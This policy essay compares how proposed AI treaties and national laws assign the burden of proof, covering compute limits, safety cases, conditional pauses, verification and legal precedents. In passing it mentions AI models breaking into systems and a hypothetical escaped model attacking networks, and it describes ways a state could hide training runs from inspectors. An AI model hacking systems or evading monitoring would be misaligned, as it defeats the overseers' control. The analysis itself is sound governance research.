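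Under the draft, inspectors also do not have to prove what a developer intended. The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could show that an unfinished model meets that definition. It therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors need to prove only how much compute a run used and that nobody approved it. Developers have no way to rebut the presumption, so the draft would treat one that miscounted its FLOP the same as one secretly trying to build superintelligence.

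The agreement treats the two governments on the Council much more leniently than chip owners. If China suspected the United States of hiding a data centre, it could request a challenge inspection, but the inspection would require a consensus of the Council, so the United States could block it. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead if that treaty's council is divided. A formal finding that the United States had broken the agreement would probably need American consent too, since the Council makes all "proactive" decisions by consensus.

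The draft relies instead on each power's intelligence services and on "Protective Actions". A state with "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence may, as a last resort, take measures up to sabotage and military strikes without the Council's prior approval. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto criticism of its own conduct. Members must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against non-members, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft.

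Inspectors would thus need the consent of both governments to visit a suspected American or Chinese site, but an attack on it would require only one government's judgement. This seems the wrong way round, because an unnecessary inspection does far less harm than an unnecessary air strike. Scher and colleagues argue that no treaty can stop states from defending themselves, and that spelling out the conditions for doing so may help prevent abuse.

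The draft limits training compute as a substitute for limiting what models can do, because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The substitute is imperfect because, in recent years, the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen to about a third of its previous level each year. If this continued for four years, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than chips.

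### Approval of safety cases

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats having an international body approve safety cases as closer to the ideal than limiting compute, but it focuses mostly on compute because the science of AI safety is so undeveloped. It does not set a standard of proof for approving safety cases.

After approval, inspectors have to confirm that the developer follows its plan. The developer may be tempted to depart from it, because monitoring a model is expensive and the approved uses may be narrow. If the safety case covers only AI research, for example, the company may not use the model to run a pharmaceutical business, however profitable that would be. Checking the plan takes far more access than counting chips:

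| What the developer says | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|
| It trained the model as planned | Re-run parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust |
| It tested the same model that it uses | Run the tests on protected hardware that confirms which model is running |
| Its experiments gave the reported results | Repeat them, or examine logs that nobody can secretly alter |
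| Filters screen the model's output | Keep the weights at a few secure sites and monitor those sites |
| It is not developing another model in secret | Track chips, interview staff and protect whistleblowers |

Most of these methods need years of development. Existing chips may have security flaws that a government could exploit, in which case inspectors would have to read the developer's code themselves. An agreement reached soon would therefore have to give foreign inspectors the kind of access that companies and governments least want to give.

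Even perfect checks would confirm only that the developer kept its promises. The international body would still have to judge whether those promises were enough. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the verification report calls evaluating frontier models difficult for now, but suggests that evaluations might catch up if an agreement slowed AI progress.

### Pausing when tests show danger

After reviewing treaty proposals, Scholefield and colleagues propose their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would apply to civilian and military models above a compute threshold set by national AI safety institutes. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model during development, with access to its inner workings. Private auditors could examine the developer's security and management.

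The treaty's wording is ambiguous about who has the burden of proof. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the burden is on the developer. But governments have to pause development only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that the burden is on the institutes. An institute with serious doubts may be neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to determine that it is dangerous. This could easily be the usual result, since the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

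The institutes may also ask for a safety case, which would put more of the work on the developer. The treaty does not specify what happens if the case is weak, or whose view prevails if the American institute is satisfied and another country's is not. The main problem could be fixed with one more sentence stating whether a run continues while the institutes are undecided.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact also needs a rule for doubtful cases. If the brakes apply only after both countries agree that a warning sign has appeared, a country that wants to continue can block them by disputing the evidence.

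### A ban that lasts until people agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 70,000 people have signed, proposes that no one build superintelligence without broad scientific agreement and strong public support. According to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, scientists would have to agree that people could build superintelligence safely and control it.

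The default outcome is clear, but the statement does not name anyone to submit evidence or decide when the conditions are met. If 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, a government that wanted to build it could call that a consensus, while its rivals could point to the other 20%. Scher and colleagues suggest somewhat firmer conditions for ending the halt they propose, including a record of solving alignment problems over many years, but they also leave the details open.

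Public support is a separate issue from safety. People could reasonably reject a superintelligence even if it were certain to obey its owners, because they don't want those owners to have so much power. A developer cannot overcome that objection with a better safety case.

### Certifying states

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify states, not models or companies. A state would have to show that its laws and enforcement met international standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so companies in a state that failed to show this could lose access to important markets.

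Aviation has a similar system. The American regulator, the FAA, rates other countries' aviation authorities. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico for not meeting international standards, and it did not have to show that any Mexican aircraft was unsafe. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

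States can meet this burden with laws, budgets and inspection records, which are much easier to produce than proof that a frontier model is safe. However, a regulator that follows every international standard can still approve a dangerous model if nobody knows how to recognise one. Members could turn certification into protectionism by writing standards that favour their own companies. They might also find it very hard to refuse a certificate to the United States or China, whose AI products their economies depend on.

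### Claims that rivals can check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the two countries could confirm about each other. The Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation on AI safety, published the paper on 24 November. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims, then discusses three complementary ways of checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. An inspector reading training records would presumably count as oversight, a cryptographic demonstration that a certain program ran as proof, and a data centre with built-in monitoring as infrastructure.

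Amodo, a group building verification tools, gives examples of such claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: a company might say that the model running on particular chips passed certain tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This could ease the conflict between secrecy and inspection. The UN's scientific advisers say in their brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that developers' own reports do not replace outside oversight.

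The country that makes a claim supplies the evidence for it, but the agreement still needs a rule for checks that fail. Suppose two countries carry out 10,000 checks a month, and one in 1,000 fails because of a broken sensor or a software error. Ten checks would then fail every month even if neither country cheated. The agreement would not last long if each failure counted as a violation, but a country could hide cheating among the errors if nobody had to explain them.

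The two governments also have to choose claims worth checking. Inspectors may be able to confirm that a run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP or that a model passed a set of tests, but neither fact shows the model is safe.

### One training run under three agreements

Imagine a company that wants to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times an agreed limit of 10²⁴. It has 10,000 H100 chips, so at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run will take about six days. The company declares its plan and cooperates fully. The result depends on the evidence and on which agreement is in force:

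| What the evidence suggests | MIRI's compute limit | Approval of safety cases | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is very likely safe | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nobody can tell | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on how members read the treaty |
| The model is very likely dangerous | Forbidden | Forbidden | Paused once the institutes determine this |

Under the compute limit, evidence about this particular model makes no difference. The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but a general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify. If the model is harmless, stopping it is a false alarm that no amount of testing could have prevented. The benefit is that the company cannot win approval with a persuasive but mistaken safety case.

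An agreement that requires approval of safety cases has a different effect from one that limits compute only when developers have good evidence of safety. They cannot yet provide such evidence for models capable of causing a catastrophe, so for those models the two agreements would currently have much the same effect. As safety research improved, the body judging safety cases could start to approve training runs, whereas the compute limit would stay in force until someone changed it.

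The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a timing problem as well as an ambiguous default. Its institutes test a model during development, at intervals they approve. To affect a six-day training run, they would have to examine a half-trained model and reach a decision within two or three days. If they took a month, the company would have a finished model before anyone ordered a pause. The institutes could still stop further development, but someone might already have stolen the weights.

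### Declared runs and hidden runs

If the same company keeps its run secret, it submits no evidence, and all three agreements depend on someone finding the run. An obvious compromise is to make developers prove that their declared runs are safe and make inspectors prove that hidden runs exist. Inspectors would carry the second burden because an honest state, like Iraq in 2003, may be unable to prove that it is hiding nothing.

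The MIRI draft makes violations easier for inspectors to prove by requiring states to register every cluster with a capacity above sixteen H100s. An unregistered cluster is a violation whatever its use, much like an untagged missile under an arms-control treaty. When members sell chips, the burden depends on the buyer, because the draft presumes that the technical body will approve sales to other members and refuse sales to non-members. The draft does not presume approval for sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, because a country could use the equipment to build up an industry and then leave the agreement.

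The weakness of this division is that it can reward hiding. Let V be the value of a run to the developer, a the chance that a regulator approves it if the developer declares it, q the chance that inspectors find and stop it if the developer hides it, and F the penalty for getting caught. Declaring the run is worth aV on average, and hiding it is worth (1 − q)V − qF. Declaring is at least as attractive if:

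q ≥ (1 − a)V / (V + F)

The fewer declared training runs regulators approve, the larger the share of secret runs inspectors must catch to deter cheating. If the penalty equals the value of the run and regulators approve 80% of declared runs, inspectors need to catch at least 10% of secret ones. If regulators approve only 20%, inspectors need to catch 40%, or 8% if the penalty is nine times the run's value. Many companies would obey the law even if cheating were profitable, but a government running its own secret project might not.

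A determined state could make violations hard to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a training run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each centre would need about 6 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to reveal it. The report therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could also arrive too late. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has five days to answer a concern and must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Council calls an inspection. A country that waited for the answer before requesting an inspection would miss the hypothetical six-day run entirely. It could request one immediately only if it already had credible information.

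Developers could avoid declaring a large run by splitting it into several that each stay below the limit, so an agreement would have to count related runs together. Governments could abuse the declarations, which under the MIRI draft include all of a developer's training code and data. The technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China, so an honest company might end up helping its foreign competitors, a risk that a dishonest company would avoid by keeping its secrets.

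### When a state refuses access

Inspectors who suspect a secret training run often can't prove it unless the accused state lets them in. An agreement could therefore presume a breach if the state refuses entry, but let the state rebut that presumption by other means, such as electricity records or a visit by a neutral team. The Corfu Channel case is the nearest legal precedent, but it supports only part of this idea.

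In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control over its waters did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But this control made direct evidence hard for Britain to get, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that lookouts on the coast should have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and was responsible for not warning the ships.

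Britain, for its part, refused to give the Court certain naval orders, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it. They also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission after the explosions, even though Britain said it was collecting evidence.

A government could use this reasoning to argue that another state must have known about a secret training run on its territory, based on chip purchases, electricity use and the movements of researchers. But the judgment does not treat a refusal to provide evidence as proof of guilt, and it does not support states entering foreign territory to look for evidence. If the members of an AI agreement want a refusal to create a presumption of breach, they will have to write that into the agreement.

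Whether the presumption is fair depends on how often honest states would refuse inspection. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a site hides an illegal run, and that 90% of guilty states would refuse entry. If 5% of honest states would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to 67%. If 30% of them would, because such sites often hold military secrets, it rises to 25%. Cryptographic methods like those Dong describes could strengthen the presumption, because a state that can show its innocence without revealing secrets has less excuse for refusing.

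An accuser could abuse a presumption that refusing an inspection is a breach by demanding entry to a rival's most sensitive military site. The rival would refuse and be presumed in breach, even though no one had found any chips there. To prevent this, the agreement could require specific evidence before a request and limit the consequences of a refusal to further inspections or a shutdown of the suspected site. The MIRI draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Combining an automatic presumption of breach with the draft's Protective Actions would be especially dangerous, because a government could then cite a refused inspection as grounds for an attack.

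The accused state could also abuse the procedure by admitting inspectors only after removing the evidence. The MIRI draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24-hour wait, but these searches would not stop someone from deleting logs or sending a model's weights elsewhere over a cable.

### Permits that run out

Approval can shift the burden of proof to the regulator, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. An expiring permit would return the burden to the developer at regular intervals. For example, a company might have to show every six months that its model was still acceptably safe, using new tests and records of real incidents. If the judges could not agree, the permit would lapse. Deadlock also led to the stricter result under the sanctions mechanism in resolution 2231 on Iran.

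The closest provision in the MIRI draft has the opposite effect. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the compute limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If the head lowered the limit, the United States or China could restore the old one by withholding approval. Where the burden falls depends on whether the permission or the restriction expires.

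Permits can also remain in force after their expiry dates. Under American rules, a nuclear plant that applies for renewal early enough may keep operating until the regulator decides. The licence for Indian Point 2, a reactor near New York City, was due to expire in September 2013, but the plant ran for almost five more years before the regulator renewed the licence. This rule protects a company from losing its business because officials are slow, but letting the activity continue while the regulator is undecided removes much of the point of an expiry date. An AI agreement could allow one short extension while the judges finish their work, after which the permit would lapse.

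Rival governments could abuse expiring permits by delaying every renewal until they got a concession on trade or another issue. Developers could abuse them by making their models so useful to hospitals, banks and armies that no regulator would dare let a permit lapse. Short permits may make this worse, because officials who renew the same permit twice a year may stop reading the evidence.

Letting a permit expire is effective only if someone can still stop the activity. A company can pause a training run or switch off a model on its own computers. But once it has published the model's weights, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model after the permit expires, so the developer would have to prove that release was safe before publishing them.

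## Would states agree to carry the burden?

An AI agreement can put the burden of proof on a state only if that state consents or someone else can impose it. A reluctant government starts from a strong legal position, as judgments from 1927 and 2010 show.

### Where the law starts

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus struck the Turkish coal ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a court there sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France told the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, that Turkey could try him only if it could point to a rule allowing the trial, while Turkey argued that it could try him unless a rule forbade it.

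The judges split evenly, and their president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court reasoned that the rules that bind states come from their own free will, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers have criticised the judgment ever since, and later treaties reversed its result for collisions at sea. But governments still rely on the general idea. Applied to AI, it means that a country may train any model it likes on its own territory unless it has accepted a rule against it.

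The same judgment protects that country from inspectors. The Court said the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it. So where the law is silent, a state may train the model while foreign inspectors may not enter its territory to inspect it.

Unlike the Lotus case, which was about which rules exist, the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) involved a dispute over facts. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina feared pollution. Argentina argued that the two countries' 1975 treaty protecting the river called for precaution and so reversed the burden of proof, requiring Uruguay to show that the mill that had been built was harmless. Uruguay answered that only an explicit treaty provision could reverse the burden.

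The Court held that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, and that a precautionary approach does not reverse this burden. It found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform Argentina and negotiate, but it found no conclusive evidence against Uruguay on pollution, so the mill kept running.

Argentina still gained something from the case. The Court expected Uruguay to help by providing evidence it held. It also recognised a general duty to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that might do significant harm across a border, although each state decides what its assessment must contain. A government could argue by analogy that another state should study what a dangerous training run might do to its neighbours before permitting it. That state would then have to produce evidence, but its neighbours would still have to prove their case.

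Ambrus (2012) notes in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* that, on one interpretation, the precautionary principle shifts the burden in decisions between states. After the pulp mills judgment, a government that relied on this interpretation in court would probably lose. States that want to reverse the burden have to write that into a treaty, as they did for dumping at sea and trade in endangered species. The Security Council can also impose a reversed burden, as it did on Iraq, but not on a permanent member that vetoes the resolution.

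### Showing the evidence to a rival

A rival who read a good safety case for a frontier model would learn how the developer trained it, what it can do and which attacks its safeguards fail to stop. Companies would lose trade secrets, and armed forces would reveal their capabilities and weak points.

Secrecy hurts a state more under affirmative safety than under violation-based oversight. A state accused of breaking a rule can withhold a document and still win, because its accuser may then lack proof. But if the state has to prove safety, it loses by withholding too much, even if its reasons are honest.

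One reply is that foreign governments do not need to see the evidence. Aviation works this way under the Chicago Convention, but its regulators have had decades to learn how far they can trust each other. The United States and China have no such history with each other on AI.

A neutral verifier is a more promising answer. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that countries without frontier laboratories are well placed to check an agreement. An inspector from a country with such laboratories might go easy on them or use a visit to learn a competitor's methods. Australia has no frontier developer or programme that could benefit from either.

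The article acknowledges that neutrality has limits. Australia is an American ally, so Beijing is unlikely to trust it as much as Washington does, and the article describes it as a contributor to a multinational body. A country allied with neither side would have no use for the secrets itself, but it could still pass them to someone who would, or lose them to hackers. A body that held every leading developer's safety evidence would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

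The other difficulty is that a country without frontier developers has fewer people who can judge a safety case. Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in late 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, far less than one frontier training run costs. The institute advises the government and has no explicit mandate for verification. Such a body could count chips or read electricity meters much more easily than it could decide whether a model might escape human control.

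The Lowy Institute also points to the 1996 test-ban treaty. The negotiations required consensus, so one state could block the text indefinitely. Australia therefore took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring stations and related facilities, the third most of any country. This shows that a middle-sized state can rescue a negotiation and build a good verification system, but Australia could not make every nuclear power ratify the treaty.

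### Rivals as judges

Suppose American inspectors had to approve a Chinese training run. A refusal would slow a competitor, and the US government might welcome that, whatever the inspectors thought of the model.

The burden of proof determines how dishonest a hostile judge would have to be to block a run that should be allowed. Suppose the agreement requires 95% confidence that a run is safe, and the evidence would leave a fair judge 97% confident. Under affirmative safety, a hostile judge can block the run by claiming to be 94% confident, which is only three percentage points too low and impossible to disprove. Under violation-based oversight with the same standard, the judge would have to claim to be 95% sure of danger when the honest figure is 3%, and few governments could defend that in public. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese officials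 would have some reason to see a narrow refusal as an extension of that policy.

Reciprocity offers some protection, because a government that unfairly blocks its rival's training runs can expect the same treatment. But the two governments might also approve each other's doubtful runs. Both could then say that a foreign power had checked their models, though the public would be no safer.

Other treaties keep the parties to a dispute from judging it. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), citizens of the countries in a dispute cannot sit on the panel that hears it unless both sides agree. An AI agreement could copy this rule and also require judges to publish reasons for a refusal, which the developer could answer. A powerful state could still obstruct the institution. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new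 cases.

### Enforcement against a permanent member

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and both countries can veto any enforcement resolution in the Security Council. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed a Council resolution calling for compliance with the ruling.

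Members could agree in advance on penalties that do not require a Council resolution. A state that trains a model without approval could lose access to advanced chips, or its models could be shut out of other members' markets. The other members could also lift the limits on their own AI development. However, the dispute over the return of UN sanctions on Iran suggests that states friendly to the offender would refuse to apply these penalties.

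The veto is as much an objection to violation-based oversight as to affirmative safety. If the United States ignored a compute limit, the Council could not punish it under either approach. Washington and Moscow kept several arms-control treaties for decades, even though no court or council could compel them, because each wanted the other's limits to last. An AI agreement between great powers would have to survive for the same reason.

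### States without frontier models

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states discriminatory. Governments without frontier models could suspect that an AI agreement would give similar privileges to a few rich countries and their companies. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development.

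A duty to prove safety would at first be fairer than the nuclear bargain, because it would fall on the countries with the most capable models. It would become less fair as other countries caught up. A country that did so in 2030 would have to justify a model that today's leaders could train without permission, and the leaders could reuse safety cases that the newcomer had never seen.

The best answer is to make the leading countries prove the safety of models they already use, share their methods for doing so, and give other countries access to approved models and seats among the judges. Countries without frontier developers also have a strong interest in the rule, since a global catastrophe would harm them too.

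### What governments ask of developers at home

Governments have gone further with their own companies than with each other. The European Union and China have binding rules, and the United States has a voluntary accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation for the United States.

| Measure | What the developer has to do | If the evidence is inconclusive |
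|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess the risks, judge them acceptable and report to the regulator | The model may be sold unless the regulator steps in |
| China's rules for public AI services | Pass a security assessment and register | No public launch |
| White House Accord | Arrange internal and external audits | The company decides |
| Amodei's outline | Accept tests and resident evaluators, and wait before using a new model to build the next | Depends on how Congress words the law |

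The EU's AI Act contains a small reversal of the burden. A developer whose model exceeds the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but must substantiate the argument.

Developers above the threshold can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, promise not to proceed unless a model meets them, and normally send the European Commission a report by the time the model is released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The code is affirmative safety in form, but the developer judges whether its own model is safe enough, and the Commission does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

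Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce the danger if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and restrict or recall a model where necessary. The Commission therefore has the burden of proof for intervening, but the standard is much lower than proof that a catastrophe is likely. For a regulator worried about missing dangers, the lower standard may matter more than who has the burden.

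China's rules are closer to affirmative safety because they refuse permission by default. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a manual check of 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

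A service could thus give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass. This pass mark is tolerable because the standard mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. China has shown that a government can make developers of advanced AI wait for permission, but the evidence it requires was never meant to answer the much harder question of whether the risk of loss of control is below 1 in 100,000.

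The assessment also comes too late for some dangers, because these rules do not apply when a Chinese laboratory trains a model and uses it internally without offering it to the public. The EU Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An international agreement would most need evidence about military AI, but neither the Chinese rules nor the EU Act makes a government prove that its own military systems are safe.

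### The American argument

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several of the companies had disclosed break-ins by their models that summer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this. The controls should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

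The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and wants the companies to police themselves. It follows neither of the two rules, because nobody outside a company can stop a model, either by proving a violation or by remaining unconvinced that it is safe. The accord mentions the possibility of a later law, and the audits could still produce useful evidence for one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

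Two months later Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a system for pacing frontier development as a whole. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could also have the power to block a model's training or release.

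Under a fixed wait, nobody has to prove anything. Evaluators get 90 days to look for problems, and if they find nothing conclusive, the developer carries on. A power to block could place the burden on either side, depending on whether officials must show that a run is too dangerous or must refuse it unless they are satisfied that it is safe. Amodei seems to favor something short of a general reversal of the burden, since he thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable and that developers can build it safely.

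OpenAI's proposal that developers prove their safeguards at each new threshold comes closer to affirmative safety. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can afford its fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. He has a point about costs, since a company that adapts fifty models for fifty customers could not write a safety case for each.

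Limiting the law to frontier models, as Amodei proposes, would spare most of these businesses, but it would still need a rule for when a business that modifies a frontier model becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's guidelines on the EU Act, that happens roughly when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Exempting small models also has risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks praised an accord that calls on the largest companies to get outside audits, so he mainly objects to making such duties compulsory for everyone.

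According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm if they failed to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. In most such lawsuits the injured person has to prove that the company was careless, so a law could require developers to prove safety before release and still leave victims with the burden of proof afterwards.

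*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders have called for AI legislation. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a federal law that makes developers prove safety looks unlikely while Trump opposes it. If he will not impose that duty on American companies, he is even less likely to accept it in an agreement with China.

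### What governments accept from each other

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the industry, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei, by contrast, thinks the American lead leaves enough time for reasonable precautions.

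The next day France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control. He also asked for common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance.

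This presented affirmative safety to the Council almost explicitly, but it came from a company, and briefings are not binding. Altman added that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that is a risk threshold of zero, which no reactor or aircraft could meet. A treaty would need a number that developers could at least try to meet.

Later that week Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, and the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment on the channel. The channel puts no burden of proof on either government, but it could still prevent a dangerous mistake if, for example, an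 escaped American model attacked Chinese networks and Beijing had to decide within hours whether the attack was an act of war.

According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Beijing generally favours a role for the UN and respect for each country's sovereignty. None of this commits China to proving anything to another state. "Human control" could mean that developers must demonstrate control before training, or that a government may object once control has visibly failed. The second reading is more compatible with sovereignty in the sense of the Lotus judgment.

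Britain has proposed the most specific plan for a wider group. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
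- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The guardrails would create duties to disclose evidence and submit to checks, but they do not settle what happens if the independent experts cannot tell whether a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This would be enough to halt the more powerful systems under affirmative safety, but not under violation-based oversight. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami.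 A provision on inconclusive evidence would do more to define the compact than the four guardrails do.

### What could change the prospects

A serious incident could change governments' minds quickly. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours. By September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which took effect a month later. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which set up a system of national reports, was not adopted until 1994.

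Within months of the disaster, states thus had a duty to inform each other, but eight years later they still had no duty to prove to other states that their reactors were safe. AI seems to be following the first part of this pattern. A summer of break-ins was followed by an incident channel and an accord that mentions hacking. A worse incident might lead governments to ban the practice behind it, such as connecting a model under test to the internet. Such a ban would regulate conduct, so inspectors could enforce it in the traditional way, by proving violations.

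States might accept the burden of proving safety if their rivals had to carry it too. Suppose a government thinks a rival's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost the government's own country $10 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion. If making the rival prove safety halved that chance, the rival's duty would be worth $50 billion to the government, which could reasonably accept long delays and the loss of some secrets in return. If the government put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the same duty would be worth only $500 million.

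Much of the disagreement between governments probably comes from this estimate. Burnham speaks of a "dangerous tipping point", while ABC News reports that Trump continues to call fears about AI a "hoax". No treaty clause will persuade a government to make sacrifices to guard against a danger it does not believe in, but better evidence of the danger might.

Reciprocity is also harder when one side is ahead, because a duty to prove safety that starts at a capability threshold affects the leader first. If the leader is eight months ahead and needs six months to prove its model safe, a follower still below the threshold can keep working and cut the gap to two months. The follower must then prove its own model safe, but it may be able to copy much of the leader's safety case. An American government would probably insist on a duty that slows both countries equally, and China would ask why it should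 stay permanently behind. Sharing safety methods makes the world safer, but it also makes this bargain harder because it shortens the follower's delay.

Checks that reveal less would help with secrecy and distrust of rival judges. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can distinguish AI training from other computation. An inspector could read a meter without seeing any code, and two hostile governments could read the same meter. Shih and colleagues, whose paper has American and Chinese co-authors, caution that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing.

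The least intrusive checks also provide the least evidence. An electricity meter can indicate how much computing a data center does but not whether a model is safe, so progress in verification will make compute limits acceptable to rivals sooner than it makes safety cases acceptable.

Governments can test these methods before they agree on any rule. The Lowy Institute suggests voluntary pilots in Australia, which has 160 data centres and another 90 in development. Monitoring equipment would be installed and researchers allowed in. A pilot would not commit the United States or China to anything, but it could show them how often honest operators set off alarms. Both would want to know this before letting foreign inspectors monitor their data centres.
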